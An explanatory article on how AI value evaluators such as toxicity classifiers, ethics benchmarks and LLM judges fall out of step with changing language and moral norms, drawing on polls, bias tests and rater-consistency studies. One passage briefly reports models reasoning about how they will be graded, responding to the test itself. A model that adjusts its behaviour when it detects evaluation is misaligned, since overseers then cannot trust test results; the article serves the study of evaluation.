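# Keeping AI value evaluators current as social norms change

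## What a value evaluator is and how it goes out of date

A value evaluator is a tool that scores text, or the behaviour of an AI system, against a standard of what is offensive, harmful or morally acceptable. The standard might count a certain slur as abuse, for example, or require a chatbot to refuse to help with fraud. Social media companies use value evaluators to find abuse in users' posts, and AI developers use them to check training data and their own models' answers. Someone sets the standard at a particular date, but people's judgments, their language and the AI systems being tested keep changing, so the same score may mean something different in 2026 than it did in 2020.

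### Three kinds of evaluator

A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from human labels to score how rude, abusive or hateful a text is. Perspective API, Google's commercial scoring service, is a well-known example. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) tested a less familiar one called RoBERTa-hate-speech, a general language model trained further on 11 English data sets for hate and toxicity. The labels determine what such a classifier counts as toxic. Training compresses thousands of human judgments into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can read a rule from those numbers.

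The labels may not share one standard. Jin and colleagues used two English data sets of tweets. Experts had labelled one for sexism and racism, and a gender-studies specialist had reviewed their work. Crowdworkers had sorted the other into normal, spam, abusive and hateful tweets. To compare the two, the researchers dropped the spam and merged the remaining categories into "abusive" and "non-abusive", so the "abusive" label combined judgments from groups who had been answering different questions.

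A value benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers, which researchers use to score an AI system's values or safety. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday morality section, a narrator describes doing something, and the model must predict whether the act was clearly wrong. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. The researchers took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, keeping posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment.

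The ETHICS benchmark marks a system's answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference labels, which are answers given by people. Those labels were local from the start, as annotators in India matched 93.9% of them on the everyday-morality test and disagreed with the rest. The labels are still in use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used them to mark four open-weight models more than five years after the benchmark appeared.

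The newest kind of evaluator is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to grade the outputs of other systems. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes Aymara AI, a platform that turns a safety policy written in ordinary language into adversarial prompts (requests designed to provoke a violation) and uses an AI rater to score the replies. The standard here is mostly a written document. When a judge or classifier receives its rules at the moment of scoring, those rules are a policy prompt, and whoever owns them can change the standard by editing the text, without retraining the model.

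No policy covers every case, and in the cases it misses, the verdict depends on what the judge model learned in training. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, gives some idea of how much judges can differ. It had Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 annotate conversations for shifts in the values the agents expressed, and compared them with two human annotators on 40 of those conversations. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini reached 0.41 with the humans and GPT-5.2 only 0.10. Gemini also agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). These figures are rough, since they come from 40 conversations and two people, but replacing one judge with the other would clearly have changed the standard, and no document would have recorded the change.

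### Labels that record beliefs and labels that record a rulebook

Nearly all of these tools rely, directly or indirectly, on human labels, and raters can give the same label in answer to different questions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labels descriptive when they record the raters' own beliefs, and prescriptive when they record how raters applied someone else's rules.

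Their experiment shows how much the two can differ. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asked every group to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech.

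| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' κ discounts the agreement that chance would produce.) Members of the control group were given a definition, yet they disagreed about as much as people giving their own opinions, and on much the same posts. So a data set with a one-line definition of hate speech attached is mostly a record of its raters' own opinions.

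Updating descriptive labels means asking people again, which raises the question of whom to ask. Prescriptive labels are updated by rewriting the rule and relabelling the items under it, even if no rater has changed their mind. Disagreement among descriptive labels may reflect a real difference of belief that is worth keeping, while disagreement under a rulebook points to a rater's mistake or a gap in the rules. The two kinds of label are never fully separate, because raters fill gaps in the rules with their own judgment. A change in public opinion can therefore affect prescriptive labels even when the rulebook stays the same.

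Some data sets come with a statement of which kind they are. Delphi, an experimental model that answers moral questions, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on Delphi, presents the collection as descriptive, meaning that it records crowdworkers' judgments without adjusting them to the researchers' own values. ETHICS is harder to classify. Its labels mostly rest on workers' own sense of right and wrong, but the filtering removed disagreement that a survey of beliefs would keep, and the items on well-being required workers to rank scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical American. Röttger and colleagues think most data sets in the field were released without saying which kind they were. For those, it is unclear whether an update should begin with a survey or a redraft.

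### Four ways of going out of date

Write x for a text, y for the judgment a person makes of it, and f(x) for the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator's agreement with people is then

A = Σ P(x) · P(y = f(x) | x)

Agreement is the share of people whose judgment of a text matches the evaluator's, averaged over all texts and weighted by how common each text is. P(x) is the mix of texts in circulation, and P(y|x) is how people judge a given text. Agreement can fall when P(x), P(y|x) or the evaluator f changes.

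**Language change** changes P(x), as new words, meanings and topics appear while the underlying norm stays the same. Jin and colleagues give the example of Ghada Oueiss, an Al Jazeera journalist. In 2020, a doctored video purported to show Oueiss naked in a jacuzzi, and a wave of hateful messages about the supposed incident followed. Harassing a journalist was no more acceptable than before, but jacuzzis had not been a topic of abuse, so a classifier trained on labels from 2019 would have had no examples connecting the two.

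**Norm change** moves P(y|x): people judge the same text, or the same act, differently than they did before.

**Instrument change** alters f. A developer retrains the classifier, rewords the judge's prompt or shifts the threshold above which a score counts as a violation, and the same item gets a different result. LLM judges are especially vulnerable to this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes them as noisy measuring instruments whose verdicts vary with the prompt, the scoring rubric and the language. It also warns that judges can agree with one another while drifting from human judgment, so agreement from a second model is weak evidence that the first has not drifted.

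The last way an evaluator goes out of date is through **change in the systems being scored**. This also changes P(x) in the formula, but because different systems now produce the texts, not because people talk differently. A benchmark of single questions to a chatbot covers little of what a model does when it carries out tasks on its own. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports on harmful requests in such agentic settings, and on cases where the danger comes from the broader context and no single request is explicitly harmful. Models may also respond to the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason, in their written-out thinking, about how they will be graded. An evaluator that suited earlier systems can miss all of this even if the evaluator and people's views have stayed the same.

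*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) tracks a fixed rule for predicting which of 92,258 customers of a British bank would fail to repay a loan. The rule's errors grew because the borrowers changed. Hand distinguishes this from a change in the bank's definition of default. If the bank moves the line from three months in arrears to four, a customer can be reclassified from bad to good without doing anything differently. The bank has then changed P(y|x), the probability of a label given the customer's data, by redefining the label. A platform does the same with posts when it rewrites its hate-speech policy.

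Papers use the word "drift" inconsistently. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real concept drift. It uses a third term, criterion drift, for changes that come from the designer's own choices, and notes that these have the same effect on the learning system as real drift because the expected behaviour changes in both cases. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "data drift" and "concept drift" as other names for virtual and real drift, respectively. Jin and colleagues use "temporal concept drift" for the evolution of language, and "temporal bias" for changes in topics, language use and social norms together. A paper that reports "drift" in a hate-speech classifier may therefore have measured any of these, or a mixture.

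### One word, several changes

Real cases usually fall into more than one category. "Gammon" is cured pork, but since about 2017 it has also been a British insult for older, red-faced white men with right-wing views. *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) lists "gammon", "karen" and "snowflake" among 21 words that people used offensively in tweets more often in 2020 than in 2019. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) finds that the meaning, topic and tone of "gammon" shifted together, with the topic moving from food to politics and the tone turning negative. The paper describes such shifts as notoriously hard to disentangle and does not attempt to separate them.

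The word also exposes a weakness in the notation. If x is only a string of letters, then "what a gammon" drew one judgment in 2010 and draws another now, so P(y|x) has changed even though people's views of insults have not. Language change can be assigned to P(x) only if x includes what the words meant to the people using them. "Gammon" also involved some norm change, which is a separate matter. British commentators who all understood the insult argued over whether it was a racial slur or fair comment on a political attitude. A new dictionary entry would fix a classifier's ignorance of the meaning but would not settle that argument.

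A moderator also can't simply add "gammon" to a blocklist, because people still use the word for the meat. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon of 19 English words that gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one. The words have 117 senses in total, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. The team did not let a language model run the whole selection, partly because such models tend to treat words that have become offensive as if they always had been. For one filtering step, they hid the word and showed the model only its definitions. The same bias matters whenever a current LLM judge rescores old text, because it may flag text as insulting that no reader at the time would have found insulting.

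### A worked example

Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 comments as acceptable or unacceptable and agrees with people on 900 of them. The developer saves the comments and the human labels as a test. Some years later, people have changed their view of 60 comments. The classifier now disagrees with people on 50 that it used to get right and, by luck, agrees with them on 10 that it used to get wrong. Its agreement with people has fallen to 900 − 50 + 10 = 860, or 86%. It still scores 90% on the saved test, and will as long as the classifier and the labels stay the same.

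The net figure understates how much people's judgments changed. If the 60 had split evenly, 30 each way, agreement would have stayed at 90% even though people had reversed themselves on 6% of the comments.

Now suppose the developer updates the classifier to follow the new view on all 60 comments and leaves its other verdicts unchanged. It is still right on 850 of the 940 comments on which opinion did not change, so it now agrees with people on 910 comments in total. It scores only 850 against the old labels.

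| | Frozen test | People today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 90% | 86% |
| Updated classifier | 85% | 91% |

A team that watched only the frozen test would see a five-point loss and might well throw the update away.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured how human ratings changed over time, though for research ideas rather than moral questions. The researchers fitted an LLM evaluator to one wave of ratings, which sharply reduced its prediction error on held-out ratings. In a second wave, people rated the newly selected AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. However, participants also rated the same human-written idea in both waves, and its rating rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each participant's own shift on that idea, the AI ideas no longer showed a gain (−0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45). Without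 the unchanged idea, a shift in the raters would have looked like an improvement in the AI.

### Where the scores go

Developers use value evaluators to filter the text a model learns from, to grade the finished model, and to help decide whether to release it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that hate-speech benchmarks are widely embedded in safety evaluations. A model can therefore learn an outdated standard from its training data, and the release check can miss the problem if it uses the same standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this problem mathematically over the long run. When people use AI frequently and its alignment does not adapt, the paper finds a risk of value lock-in, in which one period's values become entrenched because AI systems keep repeating them.

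## How far human judgments of offence and morality shift

The harm an outdated standard does depends on how far people's views have moved since it was set. The longest records come from surveys about conduct, moral issues and social groups, which are only indirect evidence of how people would judge a post or a chatbot's reply. In these surveys, most everyday norms have barely changed in 20 years, while opinion on at least one moral issue shifted by 30 points and then partly moved back.

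### Everyday behaviour

Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 15 behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and eating, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral or a job interview. They used a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, and each pairing of behaviour and situation counted as one norm, for 150 in total. Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 12 of the behaviours in the same situations between 2000 and 2003. Twenty-six societies appear in both surveys, and the main comparison uses 22 of them.

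Ratings rose by 0.03 points overall (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05), a very small change on a six-point scale. Ratings of individual behaviours changed more, with some rising and others falling.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where acceptance rose (of 22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
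| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |

Norms tended to tighten for behaviours that people regard as inconsiderate (a coefficient of −0.15) or vulgar (−0.08). The researchers had predicted the opposite for vulgarity, because they expected concern about purity to fade. They suggest that people may now object to vulgar behaviour because it offends others, which would make it a kind of harm.

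Cursing is the behaviour closest to what a toxicity classifier scores. Eriksson and colleagues give it as an example of a vulgar behaviour, but its average rating rose slightly, which doesn't fit the headline finding. The vulgarity coefficient describes a trend across all 12 behaviours and doesn't predict the change in any one of them. A developer who read only the abstract might lower the threshold for swearing without good reason.

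These were convenience samples with a mean age of 27, and more than half of the participants were students. With only two dates, nobody can tell whether the change was gradual or recent. Overall, though, people still find most of the same things inappropriate as they did around 2001, and norms differ far more between situations than between societies. An evaluator of ordinary manners could therefore go a long time without an update.

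### Moral issues

Opinion on contested moral questions has moved much further. Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether each behaviour on a list is morally acceptable or morally wrong. For the latest round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone and put each item to about 750 of them, with a margin of error of ±5 percentage points.

The table combines that poll with figures from two other sources on the series. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* covers the series up to 2025, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) gives the peak for capital punishment.

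| Behaviour | First reading | Peak | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% |
| Death penalty | 63% (2001) | 71% (2006) | 52% |
| Gambling | 63% (2001) | 71% (2020, 2022) | 57% |
| Sex between teenagers | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 35% |
| Changing one's gender | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% |

Opinion on some items hardly changed. In 2001, 7% of Americans accepted married people having affairs, and in 2025, 8% did. The figures for cloning humans were the same.

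Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell by seven points between 2022 and 2023. Some of that drop could be sampling error, but the next readings were 64%, 64% and 62%, so the decline has lasted. Support for same-sex marriage, a separate question, fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in 2026. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports significant one-year falls of six to nine points for five of the 20 behaviours in 2026. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%. It will take another poll or two to know whether those falls are real.

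Alongside the long trend towards permissiveness, Americans have become stricter about some kinds of harm to others. Almost two-thirds of them accepted medical testing on animals in 2001, and they are now about evenly split. Acceptance of the death penalty has fallen by 19 percentage points from its peak.

A steady national figure can also hide large shifts within groups. Acceptance of divorce was 75% in 2025 and 74% in 2026, but Gallup found that over the same year it fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 points among Republicans. Groups within a poll are small, so their figures vary a lot between polls, but a team that checked only the national average would have had no reason to investigate these changes.

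Survey results can depend on how questions are asked, and the wording of the item on gay relations has changed. It asked about "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008. The wording probably mattered little here, since acceptance rose only from 48% to 49% when the current wording replaced "homosexual relations". The questions asked beforehand may matter more. In 2004, support for same-sex marriage was 33% in March and 32% in July, but 42% in May, when Gallup asked about gay rights and relations before asking about marriage. The wording of the marriage question also differed slightly. This gap of about ten points within a few months is as large as many of the trends that people infer from such polls.

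### Attitudes towards social groups

Many toxicity labels concern insults to a group, so attitudes to groups are directly relevant. The largest record of these attitudes comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. For its explicit measure, people state a preference, for example between thin people and fat people, on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means no preference. Its implicit measure is based on how fast they sort pictures and words. If someone sorts faster when "thin" shares a key with "good" than when "fat" does, researchers infer that the person associates thinness with goodness. Psychologists dispute how reliable the implicit measure is for one person, but averages over thousands of people are steadier.

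Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, by 22% (age) to 98% (race). Implicit bias fell by 65% on sexuality, 26% on race and 25% on skin tone, and barely changed on age, disability or body weight.

Attitudes outside the United States have changed in a similar way, but more slowly. *Global stability and change in explicit and implicit social group attitudes (2009–2019)* (Charlesworth, Kurdi and Mair, 2025) covers 1.4 million participants in 33 countries. Explicit bias fell by between 18% (body weight) and 43% (sexuality). Implicit bias on skin tone first fell and then rose, ending 20% higher than it began.

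The American trends had looked steady enough to forecast. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, checked the forecasts against data from 2.5 million new respondents from 2021 to 2024. Explicit bias against gay people was forecast to reach zero by the end of that period. Instead, the decline stopped, and both implicit and explicit bias rose at least slightly on every topic.

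The percentages in that paper can make small changes look large. Explicit skin-tone bias rose by 108%, but only from 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from −3 to +3. Most monthly averages also stayed within the forecasts' 95% range. The data firmly support the claim that progress stalled and, in some groups, reversed sharply. Among conservatives, explicit preference for straight people over gay people rose from 0.82 to 1.11. Among liberals it fell from −0.38 to −0.45, and the overall average stayed at about 0.08. A hate-speech data set that averages its raters' judgments would show almost no change here, even though conservative and liberal raters now disagree more.

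The volunteers are mostly women and lean liberal. The researchers reweight each month's sample to the same mix of age, sex, race, education and politics, which removes some distortions, but the sample still isn't random. But Gallup, which samples at random, also found that acceptance of gay relations stopped rising in the early 2020s.

Some shifts last only months. *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a study in which implicit racial bias dropped quickly after the protests and then returned. Explicit bias showed no similar drop. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who collects labels, because labels are deliberate answers and may be less affected by recent events.

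### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average can change in two ways. People can change their minds, or older people can die and younger people with different views can take their place, which demographers call cohort replacement. Write s for a generation's share of the population and m for its average view. The change in the overall average M between two dates is then

ΔM = Σ Δs · m̄ + Σ s̄ · Δm

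where a bar means the average of the two dates and the sums run over generations. The first sum is replacement and the second is changed minds.

Generational replacement changes national opinion slowly. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 81% of adults under 35 accept gay or lesbian relations, against 48% of those aged 55 and over. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die, all from the older group, that the same number of young people turn 18, and that nobody changes their mind. National acceptance would rise by 0.02 × 33, or about 0.7 points a year. From 2001 to 2022 that comes to 14 points, less than half of the actual rise of 31. The age gap was surely different in earlier years, so this is only an order of magnitude, but many people must have changed their minds.

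The cause of the later fall is even clearer. Young adults are more accepting than the people they replace, so generational replacement was pushing the figure up throughout. The nine-point drop between 2022 and 2026 must have come from people changing their answers.

In the Project Implicit data, attitudes on most topics changed within every generation before 2020, and fastest among the young. Since 2021 the young have again moved fastest, but in the opposite direction. On the explicit measure, the youngest respondents went from a slight preference for gay people (−0.17) to almost none (−0.01), while older respondents' preference for straight people rose only from 0.24 to 0.27. Charlesworth and colleagues had not expected this reversal, which undermines the common assumption that today's young people hold the views everyone will hold in 20 years.

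The speed of norm change depends on how much of it comes from generational replacement and how much from people changing their minds. Where replacement dominates, a standard goes out of date gradually, and a developer can estimate the pace from the age gap in a single survey. When people change their minds, a figure can move several points in a year and can also move back. The mix also affects how a team should collect new labels. Asking the original raters again will detect changed minds but miss replacement entirely, because it adds no raters from younger generations. A fresh sample of the current population picks up both, but the team can't separate them unless it records the raters' ages.

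### How the idea of harm widens

People can also keep the same principle and apply it to more things. In 1960, Webster's dictionary defined aggression as "an unprovoked attack or invasion". Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) note in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that the word can now cover making too little eye contact or asking people where they are from. Citing the psychologist Nick Haslam, who calls this process concept creep, they list abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction and prejudice among the other concepts that have expanded. A concept can expand to milder cases, as when a single cutting remark counts as bullying, or to new kinds of cases, as when leaving someone out of a group chat does.

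Concept creep can change labels even when the rulebook stays the same, as when raters apply a rule against bullying to more and more posts.

Levari and colleagues tested one possible cause. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". Both colours were common in the first 200 dots. After that, the researchers made blue dots rarer for one group and kept the mix constant for the other. They compared each student's answers on the first 200 dots with those on the last 200.

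The group that saw a constant mix of dots judged each shade as before. As blue dots became rare for the other group, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

In the next four studies, the researchers tried to eliminate the effect. They told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, made the change sudden instead of gradual, and asked some people to stay consistent, paying some of those for doing so. The effect persisted in every case. When the researchers made blue dots more common, it reversed, and people became less willing to call a dot blue.

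The last two studies were closer to moral judgment. In one, participants saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the other, participants acted as an ethics board and ruled on 240 research proposals ranging from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer in one of the two conditions, and participants in that condition began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have allowed at the start.

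The same shift could occur in content moderation. If a platform removes most open threats and slurs, its raters see fewer clear cases and may start to mark rude but tolerable posts as abusive. The measured rate of abuse would then fall more slowly than the real one. In the notation used for agreement between evaluators and people, P(y|x) (how people judge a text) would depend on P(x) (the mix of texts around it), though teams usually treat the two as separate.

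There are good reasons to be cautious about applying these experiments more widely. They lasted one session, so they can't show that the same process drives changes over decades. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, also cite work in which the effect occurred for judgments of women's body size but not men's. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research finding the opposite error in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects and miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. A moderator skimming a long queue for violations may be doing something closer to visual search, while a labeller judging one post at a time may be doing something more like the dot task.

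Machines may err in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network with a single hidden unit to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through the 1,000 training examples. When tested on data where that category was still rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members, but nearly all members of the common category. The training minimised total error, to which rare cases contribute little. This experiment provides no specific evidence about toxicity classifiers. But if the result carries over, cleaning up a platform would make human raters stricter about borderline posts and a retrained classifier more lenient, even if nobody's values had changed.

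### Which norms are likely to move

It would help to know in advance which judgments won't last. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for warning signs in comments posted from 2019 to 2023 in 13 Reddit communities on gender, politics, science and finance. They studied the comments' politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

The method isolates one quality of a comment at a time. A language model rewrites a comment to change that quality, for instance to make it more formal, while keeping its content. A second model, trained on a community's past votes, predicts how many net upvotes each version would get. The difference between the two predictions is an estimate of how much the community values formality. The researchers used many such pairs to calculate how strongly a community approves or disapproves of a quality (the norm's intensity) and how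 far its members agree (its crystallization).

They then split the data at 2021 and tested whether these two numbers predicted later change. Norms that people held strongly but with little agreement shifted more. This fits the social scientist Jay Jackson's older hypothesis that such norms cause conflict, which then changes them.

However, the prediction is weak. The two numbers together explain between 9% and 28% of the variation in later change, depending on which quality is measured. Including agreement raises the explained share for politeness from 17% to 23%, a useful gain, but adds almost nothing for humour. A strong norm also has more room to weaken, which could by itself produce part of the result. The inputs are noisy too, because the second model picks the more popular of two comments only 74% of the time. A team could use the finding to choose which labels to recheck first, but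 not as evidence that a label can be trusted.

The Reddit data also show a quick reversal. Around the 2020 presidential election, both the Republican and the Democratic community came to value humour and supportiveness much more, then steadily lost that preference until 2023. On r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, members who disliked the tone left to found their own forum, and the original then became less supportive and more jocular. This may be the online equivalent of cohort replacement, but it takes months because people can leave a forum much faster than one generation replaces another.

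### When a label expires

Many evaluators store a yes-or-no label, usually the majority's answer. This label changes only when opinion crosses 50%, so how long it lasts depends on how far opinion is from that line as well as how fast it moves. The share of Americans who find gambling acceptable rose eight points and then fell 14, but the majority label would have stayed "acceptable" throughout. The label for gay or lesbian relations would have flipped around 2008, when Gallup recorded 48% on each side. In the years just before and after, it would have depended largely on which people Gallup happened to survey.

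Dividing the distance by the speed gives a crude ranking of how long labels might last. The death penalty is two points above the line and has lost about one point a year since 2006, so its label might last two more years. Acceptance of extramarital affairs is 42 points below the line and rose by one point in 24 years, so its label might last about a thousand years. Neither number is a forecast. In 2022 the same calculation would have shown the label on gay relations becoming safer every year, just before acceptance began to fall. But the ranking shows why one review date for a whole benchmark makes little sense, because a date early enough to catch a change in the death penalty label would waste effort on the affairs label, and a later one would miss the change.

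Evaluators that store the share of people who object, instead of a single verdict, lose accuracy with every percentage point that opinion shifts, regardless of where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is drawn. Gambling therefore needs as much attention as the death penalty.

Wide agreement protects a judgment somewhat against change, but even widely shared judgments can shift quickly. Birth control had been the most widely accepted behaviour on Gallup's list since 2012, with little change, until its acceptance fell seven points in a single year. It would have been a low priority for rechecking. Re-asking a small random sample of the apparently settled items each year, alongside the contested ones, is a cheap way to catch such a fall.

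## Telling a changed norm from an unsteady answer

When people relabel an old item and give a different answer, a norm may have changed, the same people may have wavered, different kinds of people may have done the second round, or the instructions may have changed. Any of the last three can change a label from "toxic" to "acceptable" within a fortnight.

Small panels add to the problem. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) reports that many data sets have only three to five raters per comment. Suppose that 60% of people consider a comment toxic, and that this share never changes. A random panel of three will call it toxic by majority vote about 65% of the time, so two such panels will contradict each other about 46% of the time. Two panels of 100 will contradict each other only about 5% of the time.

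### How often raters contradict themselves

Retest instability is how often people change their answer when asked about the same item again. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) measured it for hate speech. Raters gave the same answer 74.5% of the time. The study found no loss of consistency when the language switched between English and German, although the researchers had expected one.

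Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, got almost the same result for offensive language. Sixteen American crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their answer 74.4% of the time on offensive language. They were no more consistent (72.6%) when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so much of the inconsistency probably has nothing to do with values. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people are presumably more consistent on ordinary text.

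Researchers rarely check for this. The same team searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves, only one of which concerned abusive language. Most of those that made the timing clear had repeated the items within a single session, when raters might still remember their first answer.

Raters agreeing with one another but not with their own earlier answers is poor evidence that a norm has changed. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues suggested that this pattern could mean the whole population has shifted, as it might after a movement like #MeToo. However, 14% of the offensive-language items showed the pattern after only two weeks, when a real shift was very unlikely. The team also asked two researchers to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and the sorting did not match the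 agreement figures.

### The kidney-allocation study

People also change their answers when lives are hypothetically at stake. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second of two experiments, individuals repeated their choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone preferred the same patient. In the two experiments, 10–18% of answers on controversial pairs changed. People are thus least consistent on questions that divide a population, where a majority label is also closest to flipping.

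In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session contained 60 comparisons between two invented patients, who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the features split four against four. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched which patient was on the left to make repeats harder to recognise.

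Their first measure is response stability. For person i and repeated comparison S,

RS(S; i) = (times i gave their more common answer to S) / (times i saw S)

Someone who sees a pair six times and chooses patient A five times scores 5/6, or 0.83. The lowest possible score is 0.5.

On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more on the harder comparisons. They were also less steady if they took more features into account.

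This range is closer to the 25% for hate speech than it looks. It measures how often a person departs from their more common answer, while the hate-speech figure measures how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who picks patient A nine times in ten has an instability of 10%, but two of their answers chosen at random will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

The other measure, model stability, concerns the rule behind the answers. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight and predicts a choice from the weighted total. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models, j and k, on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

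MS(j, k; i) = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so even someone with fixed principles would probably score below 1.

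Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They did the same, but started with a more complex rule |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
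| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They used many features, and the weights shifted a lot |

The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an average error rate 0.16 higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. The gap was 0.05 for GPT-2, an older language model they trained further on everyone's answers, though it did worse than the small networks for every group. Some gap is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict a person who answers the same question in different ways. An evaluator's agreement with people can therefore fall because the latest raters were less steady, and retraining won't fix that.

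The study lasted at most about two weeks, and people who finished all five sessions took 201 hours on average, or just over eight days. The 6–20% figure therefore measures short-term instability, not social change. It can serve as a baseline for roughly how many answers will change when norms stay the same.

### Reflection or fatigue

Some changes of answer deserve attention even if they happen within days. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate change, which comes from reflection or new information, from arbitrary change, which comes from causes such as fatigue and inattention. They argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. (Whether a developer may then change an evaluator's standard is a separate question, about procedure.)

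We can't tell from people's choices alone which kind of change has happened. Suppose a rater marks a joke as offensive on Monday and acceptable on Friday. She may have learned in between that the joke was a quotation, or she may have been tired on Friday, and the two labels would be the same either way.

In the kidney study, the people with steady answers used fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have been getting tired and cutting corners, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better.

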